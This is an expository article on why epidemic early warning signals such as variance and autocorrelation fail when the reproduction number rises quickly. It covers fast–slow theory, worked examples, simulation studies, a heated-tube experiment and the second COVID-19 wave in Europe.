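# Failure of epidemic early warning signals when the reproduction number rises abruptly

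## The epidemic threshold and the signals expected before it

Early warning signals of an epidemic are statistics of case counts, such as their variance, that should change in a recognisable way before an infection becomes able to spread on its own. Epidemiologists adopted the idea from research on lakes, climate and other systems that can shift abruptly. In theory, counts from a period of small, short outbreaks can show that a large one is about to become possible, provided that transmission rises slowly compared with the time the counts take to settle.

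The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case produces, and the epidemic threshold is R = 1. When R is below 1, the infection is subcritical and every chain of transmission dies out. When R is above 1, the infection is supercritical and a chain can grow until susceptible hosts run short, although many chains still end by chance in their first few generations. Many papers write R₀ for the value of R in a population with no immunity, and vaccinating a proportion p of people reduces R to R₀(1−p). O’Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence and leading indicators*, simulated a childhood infection with R₀ = 17, which puts the threshold at a vaccination coverage of about 94 per cent. At 96 per cent coverage R is roughly 0.7, so a fall of two percentage points is enough to raise R above 1.

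A subcritical infection can still cause cases. Travellers bring measles into regions that have stopped its spread, and some animal viruses repeatedly infect people. Each introduction starts a chain of transmission that may reach several cases before it dies out. Any warning has to come from these chains, because without introductions there would be no cases on either side of the threshold.

### The simplest model

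*Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) bases its theory on the birth–death–immigration process, a standard random process with an exact solution. New cases arrive from outside at the importation rate a. Each case infects others at rate γR and ends at the removal rate γ, so on average it lasts 1/γ and produces R further cases. The model leaves out the depletion of susceptible hosts, which is reasonable while only a small fraction of the population is infected.

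If m is the average number of cases present, it grows by a + γRm per day and shrinks by γm, so it settles at m = a/(γ(1−R)). The factor 1/(1−R) is the average number of cases in a chain started by one imported case: the imported case itself, R cases in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on. As R rises, the chains get longer and more of them are running at any moment.

When a chance cluster lifts the case count above its settled level, the extra cases end at rate γ but replace themselves at rate γR, so the excess shrinks at rate γ(1−R). The relaxation time is the inverse of this rate, 1/(γ(1−R)), after which about 37 per cent of the excess remains. Close to the threshold, new cases nearly replace those that end, so the excess takes longer to shrink, an effect called critical slowing down. At R = 1, the count has no tendency to return to its settled level. In *The statistics of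 epidemic transitions*, Drake, Brett and colleagues (2019) compare critical slowing down to a ball sliding through thick fluid in a well that becomes shallower as the threshold nears. The shallower the well, the longer the ball takes to return after the same push.

The variance rises for the same reason. Every arrival, infection and recovery changes the count by one at an unpredictable moment. Once the count has settled, upward and downward steps each occur at an average rate of γm, so together they add variance at 2γm per day. Existing variance decays at rate 2γ(1−R), twice the rate for the excess itself, because variance is a squared quantity. The two effects balance when the variance is m/(1−R), or a/(γ(1−R)²), which has one more factor of 1−R in its denominator than the mean.

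Autocorrelation measures how closely the count at one time resembles the count a fixed lag δ later. In this model it equals exp(−γ(1−R)δ), the fraction of an excess that remains after time δ. It rises towards 1 as disturbances last longer.

For example, an infection might last ten days on average (γ = 0.1 per day), with one case imported every five days (a = 0.2 per day).

| Quantity | Formula | R = 0.5 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.9 |
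|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of cases | a/(γ(1−R)) | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Variance | a/(γ(1−R)²) | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Relaxation time, days | 1/(γ(1−R)) | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Autocorrelation at a lag of 7 days | exp(−γ(1−R)δ) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Most of the increase in variance comes as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 42 to the variance, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 150.

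The mean and the variance are both proportional to a, so they can rise even when R does not. If importations doubled while R stayed at 0.8, the mean would go from 10 to 20 and the variance from 50 to 100, and an observer could easily mistake the increase in importations for a more transmissible infection. Relaxation time, autocorrelation and the ratio of variance to mean, which is 1/(1−R), do not depend on a. Better reporting causes a similar confusion, since it raises the average count without lengthening any chain of transmission. Brett and colleagues therefore regard a joint rise in mean and autocorrelation as stronger evidence than a rise in either alone. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, gives no warning. It is 0.71 in all three columns of the table because the standard deviation and the mean grow in the same proportion.

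These signals weaken when a model includes the depletion of susceptible hosts. In the 2017 simulations, smaller populations and longer-lasting immunity both flattened the rise. The trends vanished in a population of 100 with years of immunity, but remained informative in a population of a million. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* (2020) tests five models of a measles-like disease, ranging from a simple one to a simulation of individual people. Vaccine uptake in the models fell from 92 to 70 per cent over 15 years, and slowing down appeared before the disease returned. Variance, however, may not mark the threshold as clearly as the simple formula suggests. When Drake and colleagues tracked susceptible as well as infected people, the variance in the number infected rose steadily on both sides of the threshold as vaccination fell, without peaking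 at the crossing.

There is also some direct evidence of slowing in real populations where R is above 1. Measles in England and Wales used to peak every two years. After mass immunisation began in 1968, which pushed R down towards 1, the interval lengthened to about three years. Drake and colleagues cite this as an example of slowing, but note that a simple model predicts a larger change than was observed.

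### Reading a signal from a single series

The formulas describe averages over many copies of the same population, but a health agency has the history of only one. Analysts therefore treat stretches of that history as if they were separate copies.

Analysts first remove the trend from the case series, usually by subtracting a moving average with bell-shaped weights and keeping what is left as the fluctuations. The amount of smoothing is a matter of judgement. An average that follows the data too closely removes the fluctuations of interest along with the trend, while one that follows too loosely leaves some of the trend behind, which inflates the variance. Analysts then compute the chosen statistic, such as the variance or autocorrelation, inside a window that moves forward one step at a time, producing a new series of values. O'Regan and Drake used a window half as long as the whole record.

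Kendall's tau condenses that new series into one number. It is the number of pairs of time points in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Successive variances of 8, 10, 9 and 14 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a series that falls at every step to 1 for a series that rises at every step. It is calculated over the whole period, so it depends heavily on where the period starts and stops. Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021) point out in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* that a signal which climbs quickly and then slips back a little can score zero or below.

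A positive tau can also arise by chance, so researchers test a statistic on many simulations, some approaching the threshold and some not. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen run approaching the threshold has a higher tau than a randomly chosen run that isn't. An AUC of 1 means tau separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. An AUC well below 0.5 is also useful, because it means a falling statistic indicates an approach to the threshold.

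Early results on this measure disagree. In *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018) simulated a population of a million with one importation a week. R rose from 0 to 1 over 20 years in a thousand runs and stayed at 0 in another thousand. They then degraded the data as real surveillance does, by grouping cases into weekly or monthly reports, dropping up to 255 of every 256 cases and making the reporting erratic. Seven of their ten statistics still performed well under most conditions. Mean and variance kept an AUC close to 1 unless the reporting was extremely erratic, while autocorrelation was reliable only when the reporting period was at least as long as an infection. With shorter periods, successive cases in a chain of transmission often do not fall in consecutive reports.

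O'Regan and Drake had found almost the opposite five years before. Their statistics detected most approaches to elimination, where R falls towards 1 from above, but for emergence the AUC was only just over 0.5. Part of the difference comes from the comparison runs. Brett and colleagues compared emergence with an infection that never passes from person to person, which they acknowledge is easy to tell apart from one approaching the threshold, whereas the 2013 test of the childhood infection used comparison runs with R at about 0.7 throughout. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2018 results kept the same pattern when the comparison runs had R = 0.5. The scarcity of cases probably matters too. The childhood infection was introduced into its population of 100,000 only 14 times a year, and most of the time nobody was infected. The other infection in the 2013 study lasted ten years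 on average, and R reached 1 within about thirty years, so the counts had little time to settle.

Neither study made the hardest comparison, which is with a series that is changing for some other reason. According to Southall and colleagues, signals that easily distinguish an emerging disease from a steady one can perform poorly when they must distinguish it from a series that is shifting without approaching the threshold. For example, any alarm in practical use would have to deal with case numbers that rise because reporting has improved.

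### An alarm without a model of the disease

Physicists had a large literature on slowing down near critical points by the 1970s, before it was used as a warning. In 1984 the ecologist Christian Wissel showed that the time a population takes to return to equilibrium lengthens near a threshold in much the same way across different models, and suggested that observers could use this to see a threshold coming. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review in *Nature* by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, made variance and autocorrelation the standard things to measure. Southall and colleagues credit O’Regan and Drake with the first derivation for epidemic models. That derivation treated fluctuations as bell-shaped, which suits an established disease with thousands of cases better than one with a handful, so later work moved to the birth–death–immigration process.

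The method appealed to public health researchers because it requires so little knowledge of the disease. Forecasting an outbreak with a fitted model requires knowing how long people stay infectious, how the infection spreads and how often it arrives from outside. For a new pathogen, these are usually unknown or poorly measured. Emergence can also have different causes, such as lapsed vaccination, waning immunity or a virus adapting to human hosts, and each would need a different model. Slowing down should occur with all of them, as long as they raise R gradually. Drake and colleagues add that the established tools for tracking an epidemic are of little use before sustained transmission begins, when a warning would be most valuable.

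*Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* (Brett and Rohani, 2020) is the best-known demonstration. It trained an algorithm on simulated epidemics to recognise a combination of these statistics, then ran it on historical records. The algorithm anticipated the mid-2000s return of mumps in England four years in advance. For whooping cough in the United States, Southall and colleagues report that it flagged every state where the disease returned, along with 30 to 50 per cent false detections. That is a high rate for an alarm meant to trigger spending on vaccines or staff. The algorithm also depends on models more than the label "mechanism-agnostic" implies, because its training data were simulated.

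Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, describe empirical studies of slowing down in observed disease as scarce. They fitted models to measles in four cities in Niger, and several signals correctly anticipated re-emergence in simulations from the fitted models rather than in the raw case counts. The English mumps resurgence built up slowly over years and in many places at once, so it was about as favourable a test of the algorithm as an emerging disease is likely to offer.

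## Why the signal needs a slowly rising reproduction number

The formulas for the mean, variance and autocorrelation give the values these statistics reach once case counts have settled at a fixed R. In an emerging infection R changes, but the formulas still apply if it changes slowly enough for the counts to adjust. How slowly it must change depends on how long an infection lasts and how close R already is to 1.

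### A fast system with a slow parameter

The theory states the condition as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = f(x, q)

dq/dt = εg(x, q), with ε much smaller than 1

Here x is the variable that changes quickly, q is a parameter that drifts, and ε describes how slowly q drifts compared with x. Mathematicians call this a fast–slow system. *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) applies it to epidemics, with case numbers as the fast variable and R as the slow parameter.

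In the birth–death–immigration process, the average number of cases m follows dm/dt = a − γ(1−R)m. On a ramp, R rises at a constant sweep rate b, so dR/dt = b. Measuring time in average infection lifetimes (1/γ) instead of days gives ε = b/γ, the amount by which R changes during one average infection. If infections last ten days on average and R rises by 0.001 a day, ε is 0.01.

When ε is zero, q stays constant and x goes to its settled value. When ε is small but not zero, Fenichel's theorem applies. *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* (Kuehn, 2011) explains that the system then stays within a distance of order ε from the settled value as q drifts. This state is called quasi-equilibrium. The variance obeys its own fast–slow equation, so it follows its settled value in the same way.

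Under quasi-equilibrium, an analyst can put the current R into each settled formula at every moment as R approaches 1, regardless of how R reached that value. The statistics of a single outbreak history then pass through the settled values for R = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in order, and the variance can rise only if R (or the importation rate) has risen. All the early warning signals in the previous section rely on applying results for many populations, each held at its own R, to one population whose R changes.

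The theorem requires disturbances to die away at a positive rate at each value of q, but at the threshold that rate is zero. Kuehn's companion paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions: Normal Forms, Variance and Applications* (2011), therefore divides the approach into an outer region, where the theorem holds, and an inner region around the threshold, where it fails. The inner region shrinks to a point as ε goes to zero, and Kuehn derives the formulas for rising variance by taking ε small enough to stay outside it. In a real epidemic, ε is fixed and may be too large for these formulas to apply.

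Epidemiologists usually state the assumption more loosely. Brett and colleagues assume that transmission changes much more slowly than 1/γ, the average duration of an infection. This is too lenient near the threshold, because the relaxation time, 1/(γ(1−R)), equals 1/γ only when R is zero and is ten times as long at R = 0.9. Proverbio and colleagues instead use the slope of a straight line fitted to R. If the slope is small, they write, the usual patterns should appear; otherwise the patterns may be distorted or absent. They add that the signals should appear only near the threshold. The counts also respond most slowly there.

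### Where the settled formulas fail on a ramp

Suppose that R is rising steadily and has reached some value below 1. The counts need a time of about 1/(γ(1−R)) to adjust to a change. The time left before R reaches 1 is (1−R)/b. Early in the ramp the time left is much the longer of the two. As R rises, the adjustment time grows and the time left shrinks, and they are equal when

(1−R)² = b/γ, or 1−R = √(b/γ).

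This happens at a time 1/√(γb) before R reaches 1. From then on, the counts have too little time to respond to changes in R, so their statistics lag behind it.

The square root comes from the type of threshold, which Kuehn classes partly by how fast recovery slows on the approach. The epidemic threshold is a transcritical bifurcation, in which the disease-free state loses its stability to a state with disease present, and the recovery rate falls in direct proportion to the distance left. At a fold, the type behind many models of collapsing lakes and fisheries, the settled state disappears and the recovery rate falls as the square root of the distance. Matching the two times for a fold gives an inner region, or blind zone, whose width in the drifting parameter is proportional to ε to the power 2/3, in agreement with Kuehn's rigorous analysis. The same argument gives a power of 1/2 for an epidemic,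 so the epidemic threshold has the wider blind zone at the same slow speed. With ε at 0.01 and all other constants set to 1, the widths are about 0.05 for the fold and 0.1 for the epidemic threshold.

For a worked example, take the infection from the previous section again, with γ = 0.1 and a = 0.2 per day. R has been at 0.5 for long enough for the counts to settle. It then rises in a straight line to 1 over 500 days, 50 days or 5 days. The mean follows the equation given above, and the variance V follows

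dV/dt = a + γ(1+R)m − 2γ(1−R)V,

where the first two terms are the variance that random events add and the last is the decay of existing variance. Solving both equations along each ramp gives the values at the moment when R reaches 1.

| | R held at 0.5 | 500-day ramp | 50-day ramp | 5-day ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep rate b, per day | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| ε = b/γ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
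| Lag sets in before the crossing by, days | – | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| Settled formulas hold up to R of about | – | 0.90 | 0.68 | never |
| Mean number of cases at the end | 4 | 25 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Variance at the end | 8 | 325 | 36 | 10.5 |
| Autocorrelation at a lag of 7 days | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

On the 500-day ramp, the formulas hold for the first 400 days. On the 50-day ramp, they fail after 18 days, even though the ramp lasts five times as long as an average infection. On the 5-day ramp, they never hold, because the counts would need ten days to adjust and the whole rise takes five.

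The settled formulas give an infinite mean and variance at R = 1. The values an observer would find there are finite and depend on how fast R rose. After the 50-day ramp the variance is 36, which is the settled value for an R of about 0.77. An analyst who trusted the formula would therefore conclude that R was still some way below 1 when it had just reached 1. After the 5-day ramp the variance corresponds to an R of 0.56.

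Disturbances start to fade more slowly as soon as R rises, but a rising variance can hide this in the autocorrelation. The autocorrelation compares the count now with the count a week ago, and when the variance is rising, much of the present fluctuation arose during that week. On the 5-day ramp, about 80 per cent of a disturbance remains after a week, compared with 70 per cent at R = 0.5. But the standard deviation a week earlier was only 87 per cent of its present size. The autocorrelation is the product of these two fractions, about 0.70, which is the same as before R began to rise.

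The limit of √(b/γ) roughly marks where the error becomes large, but the error begins earlier. On the 500-day ramp, the variance is 85 per cent of its settled value when R is 0.7, 72 per cent at 0.8 and 44 per cent at 0.9. The variance lags further behind than the mean, which is still two-thirds of its settled value at R = 0.9, because new variance comes from the cases present and the number of cases also lags.

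The same lag appears in published simulations. Brett and colleagues raised R from 0 to 2 over periods of 10 to 40 years in a population of 1,000, and their signals fell further behind the settled values when R rose faster. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* reports that the autocorrelation was still below 1 in all five models when R reached 1. The study attributes the shortfall to the depletion of susceptible hosts and the speed of emergence, and notes that the autocorrelation at the threshold was lower in models where the disease returned sooner. Speed is a doubtful explanation for the most extreme case, FRED, an agent-based simulation of Pittsburgh's county. R crossed the threshold earliest in FRED, after 9.6 years, mainly because it started closest, at 0.89. FRED had the slowest rise of the five models by the study's estimates, about 0.011 a year,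 compared with 0.020 in the model with age groups. Something else in FRED's structure probably kept the autocorrelation low.

### Too few fluctuations to measure

A second limit, separate from the lag, comes from having to estimate the variance from a single series of past counts.

When N independent values follow a bell-shaped distribution, an estimate of their variance has a typical relative error of √(2/N). Case counts on neighbouring days are far from independent. Most of the people infected today were infected yesterday, and an unusually high count stays high for about one relaxation time. A window of length W therefore holds about γ(1−R)W independent fluctuations however many reports it contains, and the relative error of the variance is near

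√(2/(γ(1−R)W)).

As R rises steadily from its starting value R₀ to 1 over a ramp of duration T, 1−R averages (1−R₀)/2, so the ramp contains roughly γ(1−R₀)T/2 independent fluctuations. This is a rough estimate worked out for this example and does not come from the literature. It applies to a single series with nearly bell-shaped noise. Occasional large clusters skew real counts of a rare infection, which makes the error larger.

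The 500-day, 50-day and 5-day ramps contain 12.5, 1.25 and 0.125 fluctuations respectively. Even if an analyst used the entire 500-day ramp as one window, the estimated variance would typically be wrong by 40 per cent. For the 50-day ramp, the error is larger than the variance. The 5-day ramp is so short that any fluctuation in the case count when R begins to rise will mostly persist until R passes 1.

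Because relaxation is faster early on, three-quarters of the fluctuations fall in the first half of the ramp, when the variance has hardly begun to rise. Half a fluctuation remains after the settled formulas fail, however fast the ramp is. More frequent reporting, such as daily instead of weekly, hardly helps because it adds data points without adding fluctuations.

The analyst also has to choose a window long enough to hold many fluctuations but short enough that R changes little within it. Suppose R has reached 0.8 on the 500-day ramp, where the settled variance is 50. A window covering the last 100 days holds 2.5 fluctuations, so its typical error is about 90 per cent. Extending the window to all 300 days since the ramp began raises the number of fluctuations to 10.5 and cuts the error to about 44 per cent. But the longer window covers every R from 0.5 to 0.8, and the settled variance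 averages only 20 over that range, compared with 33 over the shorter window. Lengthening the window therefore reduces the random error but pushes the estimate further below 50. No window length removes both errors, and both are larger on a faster ramp.

In simulations by Brett and colleagues where R rose from 0 to 2 in ten years, a 100-week window spanned a difference in R of 0.38. In the one run they plotted at that speed, a chance fall in cases just before the threshold made most of the signals move the wrong way. Windows of 300 weeks gave smoother curves that responded later, and they judged 100 weeks sufficient for most of the signals. Individual readings were still imprecise. With a one-year window, a variance of 40 was consistent with any R between about 0.8 and 1.1, so the infection could have been either contained or spreading. They therefore recommend using a sequence of readings,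 which requires still more time.

Weighting recent data more heavily makes the choice of window length easier but does not remove it. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* used weights that halve every three years, so the average age of the information in each estimate was a little over four years. That is tolerable when the approach to the threshold takes ten or fifteen years. *Early warning signals*, a review of ecological research by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), describes window length as one of several sometimes arbitrary choices that affect whether a signal appears at all. The review notes that researchers could tune these choices on long climate records, but that many ecological records are too short. For a new pathogen, there is no earlier emergence to tune them on.

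One test is a useful exception because it performs better when R rises faster. Brett and colleagues fitted the birth–death–immigration process to each series twice, once with R constant and once with R rising in a straight line, and compared how well each explained the data. Their statistic, Cox's δ, depends on a visible difference in R between the start and end of the record, so a faster rise helps, and the test works best with the longest window available. When R went from 0 to 2 in 20 years or less and the window covered at least 200 weeks, the test detected emergence before the threshold in more than three-quarters of the runs. However, like other fitted models, it needs the recovery and importation rates, and even the fast ramps in these runs lasted for years. A ramp short enough to contain only one fluctuation would also give a fitted model very little data.

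Observing several populations in parallel would ease the shortage of fluctuations. If ten separate cities went through the 50-day ramp together, they would supply 12.5 fluctuations, as many as one city supplies over 500 days. The 5-day ramp would need a hundred cities to supply as many. With that many cities, it would be better to compare them with one another on a single day than to use a moving window, which mixes different values of R. The five-model study did this with 100 simulated copies to establish that slowing down was present, but used single series to judge whether anyone could detect it in practice.

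Adding more cities does not remove the lag, however. After a 5-day ramp, the true variance across cities is 10.5 instead of 8, a rise of about a third. That rise would reach twice the sampling error only with roughly 80 cities, or more if the counts are skewed. The comparison would also have to be made on the day of the crossing, which is too late for advance warning. The cities would also have to be independent and have the same R, but real cities exchange travellers, and a new variant reaches them at different times.

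### The speeds at which simulations found clear signals

Several of the best-known positive results come from simulations in which R rose slowly. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* simulated a 15-year fall in vaccine uptake. The fall affected only newborns, so immunity in the whole population fell even more slowly, and R took 9.6 to 15.6 years to reach 1. One year before R reached 1, the mean and variance had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.83 in all five models, and the autocorrelation and the ratio of variance to mean had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.81. These scores are moderate, even with perfect reporting and about a decade or more of gradual change.

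In *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing*, Miller, O’Dea and colleagues (2017) say the method's key assumption is slow drift. They simulated an infection lasting 14 days in a population of 200,000 and raised R from about 0.56 to 1 over five years.

The last two columns of the next table apply the approximations above to the published settings and show how far inside the slow regime these studies lie. For the measles-like disease, the calculation uses a duration of 13 days (eight latent and five infectious) and allows for R rising slowly at first and faster later.

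| Simulation | Rise in R | Time taken | Settled formulas hold up to R of about | Independent fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brett and colleagues, fastest ramp | 0 to 1 | 5 years | 0.94 | 130 |
| Miller and colleagues | 0.56 to 1 | 5 years | 0.94 | 29 |
| Five-model study, simplest model | 0.79 to 1 | 15.6 years | 0.97 | 60 |
| Five-model study, FRED | 0.89 to 1 | 9.6 years | 0.97 | 20 |
| Worked example, 500 days | 0.5 to 1 | 1.4 years | 0.90 | 12.5 |
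| Worked example, 50 days | 0.5 to 1 | 7 weeks | 0.68 | 1.25 |

All four published cases have more fluctuations to draw on than the slowest ramp in the worked example, and none comes close to the conditions of a rise that takes weeks. However, having many fluctuations does not guarantee a usable signal. On the ramp in the first row, a chance fall in cases spoiled most of the signals.

Miller and colleagues tested a different threat to the method, seasonal variation in R. Many infections spread more easily at some times of the year than others, for instance when schools are open, so R rises and falls every year on top of any long-term trend. They ran 250 simulations at each of 50 strengths of seasonal variation. At the greatest strength, R swung between 0 and about 1.1 within a year even before the long-term rise began, so it was above the threshold for more than two months of every year.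 At its fastest, the seasonal change in R was about 40 times as fast as the upward drift.

The best signals still worked well with seasonality. Without it, the mean, the variance and related measures had AUCs above 0.85. At the greatest seasonal strength, the AUC fell by 0.05 for the mean, 0.07 for the variance and 0.06 for the autocovariance (the unscaled form of autocorrelation). It fell by only 0.02 for a measure that adds up fluctuations within a chosen band of frequencies. School terms and other seasonal patterns gave similar results. One signal, a shift of the fluctuations towards lower frequencies, became worse than guessing, as its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.35. Removing the seasonal pattern beforehand, a standard precaution, often made the signals perform worse. Many of the series consisted of small, scattered outbreaks with no visible seasonal pattern, and the correction introduced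 an artificial one.

The signals still worked, although on a strict reading of the theory a parameter that changes this fast should have ruined them. Two features of the set-up probably explain this. First, the seasonal swings repeat, and the moving window reached up to 100 weeks to either side of each date, so each estimate covered several rises and falls and largely averaged them out. A single quick rise could not be averaged out this way. Second, the comparison runs had the same seasons, so seasonal variation alone could not separate the two groups. The remaining difference was the slow trend in the yearly average of R. Before this slow rise, fluctuations in weekly cases had an estimated decay time of about six days, which grew to about 51 days during the rise.

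Miller and colleagues kept the rate of emergence the same in every run, and they expected the signals to be less reliable for diseases that emerge quickly.

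## Tests at different speeds, from a laboratory tube to COVID-19

To measure how speed affects an early warning signal, researchers must move one system across the same threshold many times, changing only the rate. They cannot do this with a national epidemic, but they can with a Rijke tube, an open duct that starts to hum loudly once the heater inside it is hot enough.

### A heated tube

Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, used a horizontal tube one metre long, with a steady flow of air and an electrically heated wire mesh. Sound in the tube makes the mesh's heat output fluctuate, and these fluctuations amplify the sound. At low power, damping is stronger than this feedback, so disturbances die away and only faint noise remains. Above a certain power, the feedback exceeds the damping, and a loud, regular oscillation replaces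 the noise. The same instability can damage gas turbines and destroy rocket engines.

Pavithran and Sujith first located the threshold, at about 600 watts, by holding the heater at one power after another and letting the tube settle each time. They then raised the voltage at constant rates of between 5 and 240 millivolts per second, while a sensor recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second. Two statistics gave usable warnings. They were the autocorrelation between successive readings and the Hurst exponent, which describes how the size of the fluctuations grows with the length of recording examined. As the sound becomes a regular oscillation, the autocorrelation rises towards 1 and the Hurst exponent falls towards zero. The alarm levels were 0.4 for the autocorrelation and 0.1 for the Hurst exponent. They measured the warning time from the alarm to the moment when the oscillation was growing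 fastest.

Faster ramps gave less warning. Warning time was proportional to the ramp rate raised to the power −0.76 ± 0.10 for the autocorrelation and −0.84 ± 0.08 for the Hurst exponent. Doubling the rate cut the warning time by a little over 40 per cent, and a tenfold increase cut it to about a sixth. The relationship held over a range of alarm levels. A mathematical model of the tube also produced a power law, but with different exponents, so the measured exponents are specific to this apparatus.

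If the alarm had always sounded at the same voltage below the onset, the exponent would have been −1. The measured exponents are closer to zero, so on faster ramps the alarm came further from the onset in voltage, even though it came closer to it in time. One reason is that the onset moved. At 120 millivolts per second, the loud oscillation began about 470 watts beyond the 600-watt threshold, because the quiet state persists for a while after it becomes unstable. Some of the warning time on a fast ramp can therefore fall after the threshold, and that part would not count as warning that R is about to reach 1.

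The tube also crosses a different kind of threshold from an epidemic. Its transition is a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to an oscillation that is large from the start. At the epidemic threshold, the long-run level of infection rises continuously from near zero. As a result, different statistics work best in the two systems. Variance stayed low in the tube almost until the onset of oscillation, but it is among the best signals in many epidemic simulations.

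The amount of data differs even more. Each one-second window covered at least 100 cycles of the sound. If one cycle corresponds to one ten-day infection, a window of case counts covering as many cycles would last nearly three years. The tube experiment is therefore good evidence that a faster approach shortens the warning even when data are plentiful, but it doesn't show what happens when the approach is so short that there is little data.

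### Speed and the length of the record

A faster approach to the transition also leaves a shorter record. In *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) tried to separate the effect of speed from that of record length by simulating animal populations under increasing harvest. They used one model with a fold bifurcation and one with a transcritical bifurcation, the type found in epidemics. The population in the second model is declining towards extinction, so it resembles an infection being eliminated by vaccination more than an emerging one. They simulated eleven rates of increase in harvesting, including zero, with 100 runs at each.

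The effect of speed on the same runs depended on how much of each series was analysed. Faster harvesting produced stronger trends in the indicators when only the last 240 time points of every series were kept, but slower harvesting generally produced stronger trends when the full series were used. In the transcritical model, the last 240 steps of the slowest ramp cover only about a quarter of the total rise in harvesting, so the indicators have little room to change. On the fastest ramp, the same number of steps covers the whole rise, which explains the first result.

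Which result matters depends on how the observer gets the data. Someone with a fixed archive, such as thirty years of fishery counts, will see a clearer trend if the fishery has been changing quickly. But a health agency facing a new pathogen starts watching now and continues until the threshold, so it will collect more data if the change is slow.

The one exception to the reversal was the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, in the transcritical model. Its trend hardly depended on how quickly harvesting increased when the series kept their full lengths. This offers only limited encouragement for epidemics, where variance is a leading candidate, because the speeds tested covered a narrow range and were all slow. The population's growth rate was 1 per time step and the fastest harvest ramp added 0.005 per step, so ε in the fast–slow theory was at most 0.005, half its value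 on the 500-day ramp in the earlier worked example. Even the fastest run contained roughly 100 independent fluctuations.

Tredennick and colleagues found a clearer loss of signal when they varied speed in their fitted models of measles in Niger. They started each simulation just after a hypothetical outbreak that had infected some of the susceptible people, and let births replace them until R returned to 1. After a severe outbreak this took many years, and the mean, variance and autocorrelation were good at distinguishing the second half of the wait from the first. After a mild outbreak R returned to 1 sooner, and the same signals were weaker. In most of the cities, the AUC was already low when the outbreak had left half the usual number of susceptible people.

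Tredennick and colleagues then checked how often simulated outbreaks cut the pool below half. All of them did in Niamey, the capital, but only 21 per cent did in Maradi and fewer than 1 per cent in Agadez. So in most of these cities the pool typically returned to the threshold faster than it had in the tests where the signals did well. Faster returns also came with shorter records in these runs, and they attribute the loss of performance partly to less precise estimates from shorter windows.

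### The second COVID-19 wave in 27 countries

Europe's second COVID-19 wave allowed a test on real case counts. Lockdowns had pushed R below 1 in the spring of 2020, and over the following months it climbed back above 1 in one country after another. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) examined this rise in 27 countries, using daily case reports from March to October 2020.

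For each country they estimated R day by day and selected the period from its lowest point after the first wave to its highest point after passing 1. They then calculated ten indicators in moving windows:

- the mean, the variance, the coefficient of variation and the ratio of variance to mean;
- the autocovariance, the autocorrelation and the decay time of fluctuations;
- the skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution, and the change in variance from one day to the next.

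According to theory, all of them except the coefficient of variation should rise. To test whether a trend could be due to chance, Dablander and colleagues fitted a standard time-series model with no long-term trend to each country's data and generated 500 artificial series from it. They counted a country's Kendall's tau as significant at the 5 per cent level if it was extreme compared with the values from the artificial series.

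Most of the significant changes were in the wrong direction. The published country totals add up to 22 significant rises and 61 significant falls among 270 combinations of country and indicator, with no clear trend in the rest. Germany had one rise and six falls. Latvia and the United Kingdom had the most rises, with three each. Other window lengths gave the same overall pattern.

The chosen period favored the method. It ran from the lowest R to the peak of R, so it left out the steepest part of the first wave's decline and included days when R was already above 1 and a second wave could be under way. However, Dablander and colleagues did not correct for changes in testing, which could have shifted the estimated date at which R crossed 1.

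#### An unfinished decline and a fast rise

In the summer of 2020, case counts were still falling from the first wave when R began to rise again, and R then rose quickly. Either condition alone could ruin an early warning signal. Dablander and colleagues separated the two in a simulation of a million people, in which an infected person spends on average 5.2 days incubating the disease and 10 days infectious.

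The simulated first wave started with 10,000 people infected and R at 3. Control measures brought R down to 0.5 within 25 days. R then stayed at 0.5 for 25, 50, 100 or 200 days, to vary how far the first wave had faded. Finally, it rose to 1 over 25 to 200 days, to vary how fast R approached 1. For comparison, other runs kept R at 0.5 with no second wave. Each setting had 500 runs.

With R at 0.5, about 39 per cent of an excess of infections in this model remains after 25 days, 15 per cent after 50 days, 2 per cent after 100 days and almost nothing after 200 days. A first wave of more than 10,000 would therefore leave at least 1,500 after 50 days, while imported infections alone, at about 20 a day, would keep around 400 people infectious. The count at 50 days is still mostly the tail of the first wave, and its mean and variance are falling steeply, which hides the small fluctuations that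 could show slowing down.

The results match this arithmetic. After 200 days at R = 0.5, every indicator except the kurtosis and the coefficient of variation performed well. After 100 days, most were weaker, although the mean and variance still performed well. After 50 days, the variance also performed worse, and when R then rose to the threshold of 1 in less than 75 days, the autocorrelation, autocovariance, decay time and ratio of variance to mean tended to fall during the rise. After 25 days, these problems were worse.

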